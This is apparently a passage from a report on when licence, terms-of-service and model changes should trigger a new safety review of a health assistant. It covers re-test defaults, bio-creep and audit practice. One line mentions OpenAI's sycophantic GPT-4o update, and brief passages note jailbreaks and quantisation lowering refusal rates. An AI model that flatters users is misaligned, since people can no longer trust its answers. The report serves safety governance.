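Terms for a hosted service change more often. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists six superseded versions of its Gemini API terms dated 2025, two of them ten days apart. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers ties its content policy to a particular model version, so a team that uses a fixed snapshot is generally still subject to the provider's latest policy.

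Providers give some notice of policy changes. Anthropic published its latest usage policy five weeks before it took effect on 12 November 2026, and offers to email customers about such updates. OpenAI announced its *Usage policies* (2026) in a dated changelog 30 days before they took effect on 20 November.

The same model can be available under either a licence or terms of use. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) states that anyone can download the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. But according to a reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who use Gemma through Google's API must follow the company's service terms and prohibited use policy. If the assistant's team switched from its own copy of Gemma 4 to Google's API, it would take on new restrictions without changing models.

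### When a restriction disappears

Use restrictions in a licence can act as a safeguard, which the team may lose when it installs a new version under a different licence. Under the older Gemma terms, anyone who shares a Gemma model, even through an API, must include Google's use restrictions in their own agreements as an enforceable clause. Apache 2.0 contains no use restrictions and no such requirement.

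Suppose the assistant's team uses an older Gemma model and sells the assistant to clinics under a contract that forbids all the uses Google prohibits. When the team moves to Gemma 4, which is licensed under Apache 2.0, a lawyer could reasonably delete that clause because Google no longer requires it. The clinics could then use the assistant in ways the reviewers had ruled out. The team can keep the clause under Apache 2.0, but someone has to know that the approval depended on it.

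Providers of hosted models also drop restrictions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that on 12 November Anthropic lifted its blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. Anthropic still forbids misleading voters and impersonating candidates. A company that sells a Claude-based writing tool to political campaigns might have skipped tests of targeted persuasion because Anthropic's terms prohibited it. The company now needs to run those tests or prohibit the use itself.

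The policy change doesn't show whether Claude has become more likely to write such messages. Anthropic could have changed its filters on the same day, months earlier, or not at all. The company would have to run its tests to find out.

It should also check the terms of its fallback model. OpenAI still bans political campaigning, so if the tool switched to an OpenAI model during an outage, a use that Anthropic allows could breach OpenAI's policy.

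### When a permitted use becomes forbidden

New wording can also rule out something that an approved system already does. If a product interprets someone's symptoms or test results to triage or diagnose them, Anthropic classes this as a high-risk recommendation. A qualified person must review each recommendation before it reaches the user and must be able to change it. The product must also tell the user that AI was involved.

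The health assistant wouldn't meet this requirement because its nurse looks only at flagged conversations, up to a day after the user has read the answer. The requirement doesn't apply to general information, such as how a treatment works, but users ask the assistant about their own symptoms.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the changes clarify existing rules, including those for health. The team might therefore discover that its assistant hadn't complied with the old policy either. It would still need a re-review, because every way of complying changes the system:

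- **Reviewing every answer:** If the hosted model gives 10,000 pieces of personal advice a month and a clinician spends two minutes on each, the reviews take 333 hours, or about two full-time clinicians. Users also have to wait for their answers.
- **Giving only general information:** The team has to rewrite the prompts and filters, then test whether the assistant really avoids personal advice.
- **Changing the model:** The team could send hard questions to its open-weight model, if that model's licence allows it. This might satisfy the lawyers within a day, but the weaker model could get more doses wrong.

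Moving to OpenAI probably wouldn't avoid the problem, because its policy prohibits tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also bans automating high-stakes medical actions without human review.

OpenAI's policy bars customers from using its models' outputs, including outputs from evaluations, to train a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's. If the hosted model came from OpenAI, the team couldn't fine-tune its open-weight model on the stored test answers to take over the hard questions from it.

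A customer can also lose access because of a rule that applies to another company. Services must get OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. An ordinary app that uses an OpenAI model doesn't need this approval, but a team that reaches OpenAI through an intermediary should ask whether the intermediary has it.

### Terms that restrict testing

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they surveyed restricted benchmarking or had terms that could extend to it. Cohere banned it explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Cohere also did well on disclosure, so good documentation from a provider doesn't mean that customers are allowed to check it.

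Providers have enforced such clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under a competition clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that a provider can use a competition clause against a customer that runs benchmarks, but OpenAI is a direct rival, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a company that makes a health assistant.

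The survey dates from August 2026, and OpenAI's November policy is clearer. It expressly allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", provided customers don't use the results to train competing models. But it bans circumventing OpenAI's safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", and it doesn't define "unsolicited".

The assistant's regression set could fall on either side of that line, because sending 400 harmful requests evaluates the team's own product but is also a safety test that OpenAI didn't ask for. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for deliberately bypassing its guardrails, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". That phrase describes much of the regression set, although Anthropic may have meant it only for people who want the outputs.

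The team can ask the provider for a contract clause that permits its automated tests and names the accounts, types of prompt and schedule. If the provider refuses, or later withdraws permission in new terms, the team should start a new safety review, because the approval assumed that scheduled tests would catch unannounced updates.

Hosts can have similar terms. Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", so the team might need permission even to compare Together AI's answers with another host's before signing a contract.

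Outside assessments can fill only part of the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, says the company has invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assistant's team could learn what to look for from their findings, but not how an OpenAI model behaves with the team's own prompts, tools and search index.

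Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for good-faith testers. To qualify, a tester might have to publish its methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition would probably exclude a company testing its own product, so the assistant's team would still need permission in its contract even if lawmakers adopted the proposal.

### Left on an old version

Sometimes a team can keep its approved model but can't accept the terms of the next one. Since Llama 3.2, Meta has not licensed its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the exclusion. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

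If the assistant's team is based in the EU and uses the text-only Llama 3.3, it has no licence to download and build on Llama 4, because all the Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal.

The exclusion depends on where a company is based, not where its users live. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based outside the EU may sell products containing these models to customers in the EU, and may have its EU office work on them. European patients could therefore get answers from Llama 4 through an American competitor of the assistant. The exclusion also doesn't apply to end users of a finished product. A lawyer would have to decide whether the assistant's team counts as an end user if it rents Llama 4 from an American host and builds its own product on it.

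Staying on Llama 3.3 isn't dangerous at first, because the team's test results still apply. The risk grows because developers usually fix faults in an open-weight model by releasing a new version. If researchers publish a jailbreak that works on Llama 3.3 but not on Llama 4, the team can't fix the problem by upgrading, and the jailbreak should trigger a new safety review. The team could block the jailbreak with its safety classifier, fine-tune the old model, or choose a different one.

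Old versions can become harder to find, which is another reason to keep an internal copy. For example, Llama 3.1 70B no longer appears among Meta's downloads, and in its FAQ Meta recommends Llama 3.3 as a replacement.

The EU exclusion matters less now that other models are available. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a newer multimodal model, on 10 August under Apache 2.0, which has no regional limit. Switching to it would solve the licence problem, but the team would have to test it as a new model.

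Teams that use ordinary code can end up in the same position. In March 2024, the database company Redis moved new versions of its software from an open-source licence to more restrictive terms. Other developers soon released Valkey, based on the last open version, so users who rejected the new terms still had a source of fixes. Open-weight models are harder to maintain this way, because few groups have the data and computing power to continue a developer's training.

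Some licences have instead pushed users to update. Google's original Gemma terms required "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". In *21st February 2024*, Willison (2024) objected that protection from unwanted updates is one of the main benefits of running your own model, and then found similar wording in another licence. A team could argue that reasonable efforts don't include installing a version that failed the team's safety tests, but it would be better to settle this before accepting the licence. Google's current terms for the older models no longer include this requirement.

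### Restrictions that get lost downstream

A team may never see a model's restrictions because somebody upstream has left them out. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, call this licence drift. They collected the details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that uses the more popular models. By analysing the code, they confirmed that 136,375 projects call one of the models rather than just mention it in a comment.

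The licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. Most of the conflicts involved licences written specifically for AI models, which often restrict how people may use the models. Only 0.4% of the links from models with these licences led to a project with the same type of licence. Nearly all the others led to projects with permissive licences, which allow almost any use.

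The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. It fell to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues used the European Commission's compatibility rules, and an earlier study's rules gave 1.1%. They correctly argue that these older rules don't cover the special terms of AI licences. But their own count probably includes some projects that did nothing wrong, because a project can publish its code under a permissive licence and download the model separately, in which case the model keeps its original licence.

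A project's licence may not show the restrictions on the models it uses. The assistant's agent library, for example, might have a permissive licence but download a model whose licence forbids medical uses. The team should look up each model's licence on its developer's page.

Licence restrictions can also disappear when one model is derived from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to drift from restrictive ones, such as those for Gemma and Llama, towards permissive ones. The paper suggests that pressure to be open outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

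Releasing a derived model under a new licence doesn't necessarily remove the original model's restrictions. Google's terms for its older Gemma models apply "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". By contrast, Willison (2026), in *29th June 2026*, describes Ornith-1.0, a model built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and released under the permissive MIT licence. Willison sees no conflict because both underlying models use Apache 2.0. If the developer had started from an older Gemma model, it would have had to pass on Google's restrictions.

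### Whether use restrictions reduce harm

The best-known licences with use restrictions are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven such licences. Almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and nearly all the clauses simply prohibited a use.

A prohibition is hard to enforce once people have the weights. Meta confirms that it can't see what users send to a downloaded Llama model or what the model returns. Google reserves the right to restrict its older Gemma models "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do so on a computer it doesn't control. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that developers need tools to track whether users comply. It also found that 12.1% of models had RAIL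 licences and 61.5% had open-source licences, so anyone who dislikes the restrictions has many alternatives.

Restrictions still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. Meta's FAQ, for example, says its policy forbids an electricity company from using Llama to manage a city's grid, and a real utility would probably comply. Terms can also create duties, such as the Llama 4 policy's requirement to tell end users about a system's known dangers. Cloud companies leave compliance to their customers. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licence and use policy that customers must follow for each model.

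A restriction on use gives the provider of a hosted model, who can see users' activity, grounds to cut off anyone who violates it. Anthropic reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites. Its policy already prohibited this, which didn't deter them but gave Anthropic grounds to suspend them.

Use restrictions are therefore better at guiding careful customers than at stopping malicious ones. The assistant's reviewers could reasonably count a contract clause as a safeguard against a clinic using the product carelessly, but they shouldn't count it as one against someone who wants instructions for a poisoning. Losing the clause would make little difference to the risk of poisoning.

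### When to call the safety reviewers

Lawyers can handle most changes to terms on their own. They should call in the safety reviewers if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Did the approval rely on the old term as a safeguard or an assumption?
- Does the team have to change a component, a prompt, a filter or a human check in order to comply?
- Does the new term limit testing, logging or monitoring?
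- Does it prevent the team from installing later versions or fixes?

If the answer to every question is no, a legal review and a log entry are enough. Some changes don't even need a legal review. In July 2026, an automated service flagged a change to OpenAI's usage policies, but ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) found that only the language selector and page header had changed.

| Change | Who should look at it |
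|---|---|
| OpenAI's new language selector | Whoever receives the alert |
| Anthropic's ban on needless, sustained cruelty towards its models | Lawyers, and safety reviewers if the tests include long abusive conversations |
| OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries | Lawyers, and safety reviewers if the team's intermediary has no approval |
| Anthropic's requirements for medical recommendations | Safety reviewers, because the nurse's check comes too late |
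| Gemma 4's licence without use restrictions | Safety reviewers, who also have to approve the new model |
| Meta's exclusion of EU companies | Safety reviewers, if the team is based in the EU and relies on Llama |

Someone from the safety team should answer the first question, preferably on the day the notice arrives, because a lawyer may not know what the approval relied on. If the notice period is 30 days and testing takes two weeks, the team has only 16 days to understand the new terms, decide what to change and, if necessary, find another model.

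## Choosing the depth of the new review and acting on it

In a single week, the assistant's team might receive new licence terms, a package update and an alarm from its API detector. Different people will probably handle these, so the team needs one procedure for deciding how closely to review each change. Without one, the team may give more attention to a harmless change with a long announcement than to a dangerous change that wasn't announced.

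### Four responses

The team can respond to a change in four ways:

- A log entry records what changed, when, who assessed it and why it needs no test.
- A targeted re-test checks only what the change could affect, such as dose calculations after a change in numerical precision.
- A full review reopens the approval. The reviewers decide again whether the assistant may stay in use, though they can reuse any evidence that the change didn't affect.
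- Suspension takes the changed part, or the whole assistant, out of use. A rollback also puts the last approved version back.

How much evidence to gather and what users should get in the meantime are separate decisions, so suspending a tool doesn't mean the review has to be more thorough. The team might suspend a tool for a day and then find that a targeted re-test is enough.

### The order of the questions

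The team should first check the change against the assumptions listed in the approved baseline. If the change makes any of them false, the assistant needs a full review however well it scores on the earlier tests, because the reviewers chose those tests for a system in which the assumption held.

It doesn't matter here what the supplier calls the change. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), guidance on when a modified medical device needs a new submission, treats even a "hot fix" or a "tweak" as a design change. Manufacturers also have to consider unintended effects, such as an operating system upgrade that disturbs the device's drivers. A change intended to make a device significantly safer will probably need a new submission too. The same caution makes sense for the assistant, since an update meant to reduce wrong doses changes the behaviour that matters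 most.

If the assumptions still hold, the team should ask whether it planned for the change and tested it in advance. For example, a log entry is enough for a monthly rebuild of the search index that passes its planned tests. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) takes the same approach to medical devices.

For an unplanned change, the depth of the review depends on how severe the harm could be and who is exposed to it. Suppose the open-weight model answers 200,000 everyday questions a month and the API model answers 10,000 hard ones. One extra wrong answer per thousand would mean 200 a month from the open-weight model and 10 from the API model. But 10 wrong answers about suspected overdoses could easily do more harm than 200 about hay fever. If the worst plausible result is trivial, the team can log the change and do nothing more.

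Finally, the team should ask whether it can undo the change and its effects. It can restore an old classifier file in minutes, but it can't recall a message that a tool has sent or a dose that someone has taken. The team has to test before release when the harm would be permanent, but it can reasonably install first and test afterwards when the harm would be minor and the old version is ready to restore.

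Rolling back a change usually needs little new evidence. RAPS's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k)* reports that, under the FDA's 2016 draft, a software change that only returned a device to its most recently cleared version would most likely need no new submission. The same reasoning applies to the assistant only if all its components are rolled back together, because nobody has tested an old model with a new agent library.

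The *Significant Change Notification* rules (2026) from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, also sort changes with an ordered list of questions. A change of certification class requires a new assessment. Other significant changes are routine, transformative or adaptive. FedRAMP's 2025 draft defined a transformative change as one that adds, replaces or removes major components, and an adaptive change as one that adjusts existing components.

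These categories suit cloud security better than AI. Quantising a model, which lowers its numerical precision, only adjusts a component, so it would probably count as adaptive, the least serious kind of significant change. Yet in Kadadekar's tests, one quantised model's refusal rate for harmful requests was 68 percentage points lower than the original's. The assistant's team should sort changes by their possible effect on the approval, not by how much of the software they replace.

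### Default responses

The defaults in this table are this report's own, based on the evidence on each kind of change. No regulator or standards body has adopted them, and any legal duty to reassess overrides them.

| Upstream change | Default response | Reason | What raises or lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version, including one behind a moved alias | Full review; use the old version until it ends | Accuracy, refusals and tool use can all shift at once | Lower to a re-test if the approval included a plan for such updates |
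| Same weights in a new file | Log | The model's numbers match the baseline | Raise if the tokeniser or chat template differs |
| New tokeniser or chat template | Targeted re-test | Some conversations reach the model in a different form | Use the whole regression set if every conversation differs |
| Lower numerical precision | Targeted re-test | Refusals and calculations can worsen while the text still reads well | Use the whole set at 4 bits or below; raise if harmful answers increase |
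| Updated safety classifier | Targeted re-test | It may miss harmful requests or block necessary ones | Raise if it no longer covers a type of harm |
| Corrected articles in the search index | Targeted re-test | Only some questions retrieve the changed passages | Raise if a large update increases harmful answers |
| Withdrawn dataset | Full review | Tests can't show whether the data were lawful | Lower if the team never used the affected release |
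| Ordinary package update | Log | Most updates don't touch the prompt, tools, filters or logs | Raise to a re-test if this one does |
| Urgent security fix | Install, then targeted re-test | Attackers may strike before testing ends | Raise if the logs show a break-in |
| Compromised package or tool | Suspend, then full review | Private data may already have leaked | Lower if the team never installed it |
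| Tool with a new power | Block the power, then full review | The team may be unable to reverse a wrong action | Lower if the team's own code blocks the power for good |
| New licence or terms | Legal check, then log | Most clauses don't affect safety | Raise if the approval relied on the old wording, or the new wording limits testing |
| New fallback model | Full review before it goes live | An outage could send every user to it at once | Lower if the baseline already includes it |
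| Unexplained alarm from a detector | Targeted re-test | The supplier may not know or disclose the cause | Raise if harmful answers increase |

### Six decisions for the health assistant

Suppose the team calls the hosted API model through an alias and sees in its logs that the alias now points to a new version. None of the listed assumptions is false, but nobody planned for this version, and it is already answering questions about overdoses. The old snapshot is still available, so the team switches back to it within the hour and asks a clinician to read a sample of the new version's answers.

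The new version then gets a full review. Badagi and colleagues recommend treating a move to a new model as a separate release and changing one thing at a time. The team should therefore test the new model with the existing prompts before improving them.

Suppose the host of the open-weight model announces that it will move from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. This calls for a targeted re-test of refusals, calculations and tool calls. In the re-test, refusals hold steady, but correct dose calculations fall from 194 out of 200 (97%) to 186 (93%), below the 95% that the reviewers required. The team asks the host to keep a 16-bit version available. If the host switches anyway, the assistant stops calculating doses and sends users who ask for them to a pharmacist until the team has found another host or completed a full review.

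An update to the safety classifier is less urgent, because the team decides when to install it. In a targeted re-test, the new version blocks 12 more harmful requests than the old one. It also blocks 30 of 500 ordinary questions, up from 5. Some of those 30 come from people who have accidentally taken too many tablets. The team keeps the old version and asks the developer about the blocked questions.

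A combined score could hide a fault like this. In sample code from Badagi and colleagues, an unsafe answer still scores at least 0.8, the pass mark, if it addresses the user's intent and gets the facts right. The code therefore makes safety and factual accuracy separate conditions that no other result can offset.

The publisher of the medical articles withdraws its whole dataset after finding patients' records in it. The team takes the search index offline at once. The approval depended on the team being able to use the data lawfully, so the assistant needs a full review. Because retrieved text affects both accuracy and refusals, the team can run the assistant without search only if the original review also tested and approved a version without it. Otherwise, the team should suspend the assistant until a replacement index passes its tests.

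A new version of the drug-interaction checker can write to a user's health record as well as read it. The reviewers had assumed that tools could only read records, so this change too needs a full review. A doctor might act on a wrong entry before anyone corrects it. The team blocks write access in its own code and keeps the approved read-only functions running. If it can't block writing without also blocking reading, it disconnects the checker, and the assistant tells users that it can't check interactions.

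The last change is to the open-weight model's licence. The old licence forbade using the model to choose treatments without a clinician, and the team had copied this ban into its contracts with clinics. The next version's licence drops the ban. If the team keeps it in its own contracts, the reviewers' assumption still holds and a log entry is enough for the licence change. If the sales department wants to remove it, the team has to review the new use first. In either case, the new version of the model needs a full review.

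### Small changes that add up

Suppose the team allows an update to lower the refusal rate by at most 1 percentage point. The approved version refused 490 of 500 harmful requests, or 98%. Each of the next five updates refuses four fewer requests than the version before it, a drop of 0.8 points, so each passes if the team compares it only with that version. After the fifth update, the assistant refuses 470 requests, or 94%, which is 4 points below the approved version, and gives three times as many harmful answers. If the team had compared each update with the approved version, the second would have failed, with a drop of 1.6 points.

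Comparing with the baseline also makes it easier to distinguish the loss from chance. If four refusals are lost and none gained, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.125, which most teams would ignore, but if twenty are lost and none gained, the p-value is about 0.000002.

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They measured sensitivity, the share of ill people that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people that it correctly clears. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 points.

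When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last one it had approved, both measures declined steadily. Eight such updates would lower both by 5 points, although each improved something and a company could honestly announce it as an improvement.

Comparing an update only with the original version can also fail. In another of their simulations, the software improved for fifteen rounds, then alternately got worse and better. A regulator that used the first version as its only reference did little better than one that approved everything. Suppose the assistant's refusal rate was 94% at approval and later rose to 98%. An update that lowered it to 94.5% would still beat the original.

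Feng and colleagues solve this by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, which controlled bio-creep in their simulation of steady decline. But when the software alternately improved and declined, comparing with the latest approved version gave the best average accuracy. The simulations used simple yes-or-no classifiers and a stable patient population, so they can't show how fast a product like the assistant would decline.

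The team should change the assistant's approved baseline only through a full review. Otherwise, each log entry or re-test would quietly reset the comparison, and small losses could add up. In slides for manufacturers, the FDA similarly advises comparing a modified device with the version it most recently cleared, and assessing simultaneous changes both separately and together. The team should also keep its earlier baselines and set a minimum that it cannot waive in any review, such as a 95% refusal rate, because it could still accept a small loss in each of five full reviews.

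Sometimes a team learns that an approved version was never safe. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, covers a similar case. If a company tests a model less because it resembles one already assessed, and the assessed model later no longer qualifies as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the tests it skipped. Six months would be far too long if a system were giving wrong doses, so the team should record which decisions relied on each approved version and be able to repeat the affected tests within days.

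### What sorting saves

Suppose the assistant's suppliers make 120 changes in a quarter. The team logs 100, re-tests 15 at a cost of 2 person-days each, and gives 5 a full review at 15 person-days each. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible:

- Sorted: (15 × 2) + (5 × 15) = 105 person-days
- Full review of every change: 120 × 15 = 1,800 person-days

A quarter has about 60 working days, so sorting takes fewer than two full-time people, while reviewing everything would take 30. These figures exclude the log entries, which might take ten minutes each. If three re-tests go badly and lead to full reviews, the total rises to 150 person-days, a twelfth of the 1,800 needed to review everything.

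The saving is worthwhile only if the 100 logged changes were harmless. The team can check by picking ten of them each quarter and running the re-tests it skipped, which adds 20 person-days. If a re-test shows that a change was not harmless, the team should tighten the default for that type of change.

Too much review can lead companies to build separate versions of a product. Until recently, cloud companies with US government customers had to ask permission for each significant change to their services. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this requirement as one of the largest historical incentives for building separate government versions. In February 2026, FedRAMP began to let companies notify the government instead. A health team that reviewed every change could similarly leave clinics on an old version while other users got the fixes.

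FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* allows the programme to delay a company's changes or require advance approval for them as a condition of a formal plan to correct failings. The assistant's team could also be stricter with suppliers that have failed before. For example, if a host has twice changed its settings without notice, the team should run at least a targeted re-test for every change the host announces until its record improves.

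### Who decides and who can stop a release

The person who wants an update shouldn't be the one who decides how much testing it needs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the Code's rules on dividing responsibility for risk. It concentrates on the four roles that a company has to assign, where it sees the greatest need for clarification, and it includes a detailed checklist for them. The same roles would suit a small team:

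| Role | Who holds it under the Code | Who could hold it for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: managing the risk | Executives who run research or products | Head of product |
| Support and monitoring: assessing the risk and checking how the owners manage it | An executive who runs neither | Safety lead |
| Oversight: supervising the whole process | A board committee or independent body | One board member |
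| Assurance: reporting whether the process is adequate | Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | An outside auditor, once a year |

The head of product can propose an update and explain its benefits, and the safety lead then chooses the response. If they disagree, the stricter choice should apply until the board member decides. In a company too small for a separate safety lead, a clinician or an engineer from another product could do the job, as long as nobody classifies their own changes.

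Suspending a component should be easier than restarting it, because a mistaken suspension might interrupt service for a few hours, whereas a mistaken restart could expose users to the same fault again. The engineer on call, the nurse who reads flagged conversations and the safety lead should each be able to suspend a component without asking anyone. Restarting it should require the agreement of both the safety lead and the head of product. The right to suspend a release might have helped the expert testers who were uneasy about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

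These powers are of little use without resources. The Code requires companies to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. For the assistant, that includes a budget for clinicians' time and a password that lets the on-call engineer switch off a model at any hour. Managers also have to accept some unnecessary suspensions, or staff will stop using the power to suspend.

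### While the review is under way

The safest interim measure is usually to keep the old version running. If that is impossible, the team can narrow what the assistant does, for example by turning off dose calculations, or have the nurse read every conversation about overdoses instead of only the flagged ones. The team should be careful with measures that create a new untested system. Even making the safety classifier stricter could block the people who most need an answer.

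Releasing the new version to 5% of users limits the harm but doesn't remove it. If the API model gets 10,000 hard questions a month, the new version will still answer about 250 of them in two weeks. A shadow run is safer because users see only the old version's answers, while the team sends copies of real questions to the new version and grades what it produces. The team first has to check that its privacy terms allow this.

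Every interim measure needs an end date and an owner. Otherwise, a temporary exception can easily become the normal way the assistant runs, although nobody approved it.

Emergency changes need deadlines because the team installs them before it has the evidence. One workable schedule for the assistant would be:

- Same day: confirm that the fix works, then test the filters, the tools and a few dozen of the most dangerous questions.
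- Within two working days: run the whole regression set and compare it with the approved baseline.
- Within ten working days: finish the full review, if the change needs one.

If the team misses a deadline, the assistant should automatically go back to a narrower service, such as general information only. Extending a deadline should require the board member's consent, because the head of product will nearly always have a good reason to ask for more time.

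The European Commission's Code requires a company to complete its assessment before it makes a deliberate change. But the company can send the full report to the regulator up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the regulator considers that it is acting in good faith. After a serious incident, the company must follow its first report with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The team could adopt the same pattern with shorter intervals.

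If an emergency followed a failure, the team also has to repair its tests. Badagi and colleagues recommend adding the failed case to the test set and confirming that the tests now catch it before releasing the fix. Otherwise, the repaired system may pass only because the tests still can't detect the fault.

### Telling the assistant's own customers

The clinics that buy the assistant are downstream of the team, just as the team is downstream of its suppliers. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each risk task to the organisations with substantially more information, or more ability to act, than others in the chain. By that rule, the team should tell clinics about a new model version, because the clinics can't see the change themselves. The clinics, in turn, know which patients use the assistant and whether its answers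 feed into other software.

Clinics don't need to hear about all 120 changes. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* describes a workable way to divide changes, from a 2025 US government draft. Cloud companies could make adaptive changes without consulting their government customers, but had to consult them before making transformative ones and give at least 14 days' notice of the first meeting about the change. The assistant's team could likewise give clinics two weeks' notice of a new model, tool or use, and list minor changes in a monthly summary.

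A notice about harm should go out even if the full explanation isn't ready. It should give the dates, the affected questions and what the clinic should do. For example, it might read: "Between 3 and 9 March, the assistant may have given paracetamol doses that were too high for children. Please contact parents who used it that week." If the notice mentioned only "degraded performance", the clinic wouldn't know which parents to contact.

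### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should pick ten changes from the suppliers' changelogs and the team's detector alarms, and ask the team to show what it did about each. This works better than starting with the team's own log, which can reveal bad decisions but may omit changes the team overlooked. For changes that the team only logged, the auditor should check for a reason and the name of the person who made the decision. The FDA similarly requires medical device makers to document design changes and approvals even when they don't need a new submission. FedRAMP also requires auditable records.

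A random sample of log entries can easily miss logging errors. If the team wrongly logged 5 of its 100 minor changes, a sample of 10 has a 42% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 30 has an 84% chance. The auditor should therefore read every entry that concerns a model, a filter or a tool's permissions, and sample the rest.

Next, the auditor can choose one answer that the assistant gave a user months ago and ask the team to reconstruct how it arose. Badagi and colleagues list what the team should be able to retrieve:

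- the model version and its settings
- the prompt, including anything the software inserted at the time
- the retrieved passages and their sources
- the latest test results for that prompt

If the team can't produce these, it probably can't investigate a complaint either.

Test results alone don't show how the team reached its decision. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that AI companies choose what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, yet no rule compels them to disclose these as choices. The article is about frontier developers, but the point also applies to the assistant. If the team stopped after 400 prompts, the auditor should ask why it chose that number and whether it did so before seeing the results. Dated records of the thresholds would show when it chose. The auditor should also ask for every case in which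 someone overruled the safety lead.

The records have to last long enough for someone to check them. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to keep their main documentation for at least 10 years after a model's release and incident records for at least five. Under the Code, they should also keep track of key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods.

Finally, the auditor should watch the team carry out a suspension. The engineer on call switches off the hosted model in a test copy of the assistant, restores the approved version and confirms that its hashes and settings match the baseline. If this takes three days because the only person who knows the password is on holiday, the team can't rely on rollback to protect its users, and it will have to test changes before installation that it had planned to test afterwards.
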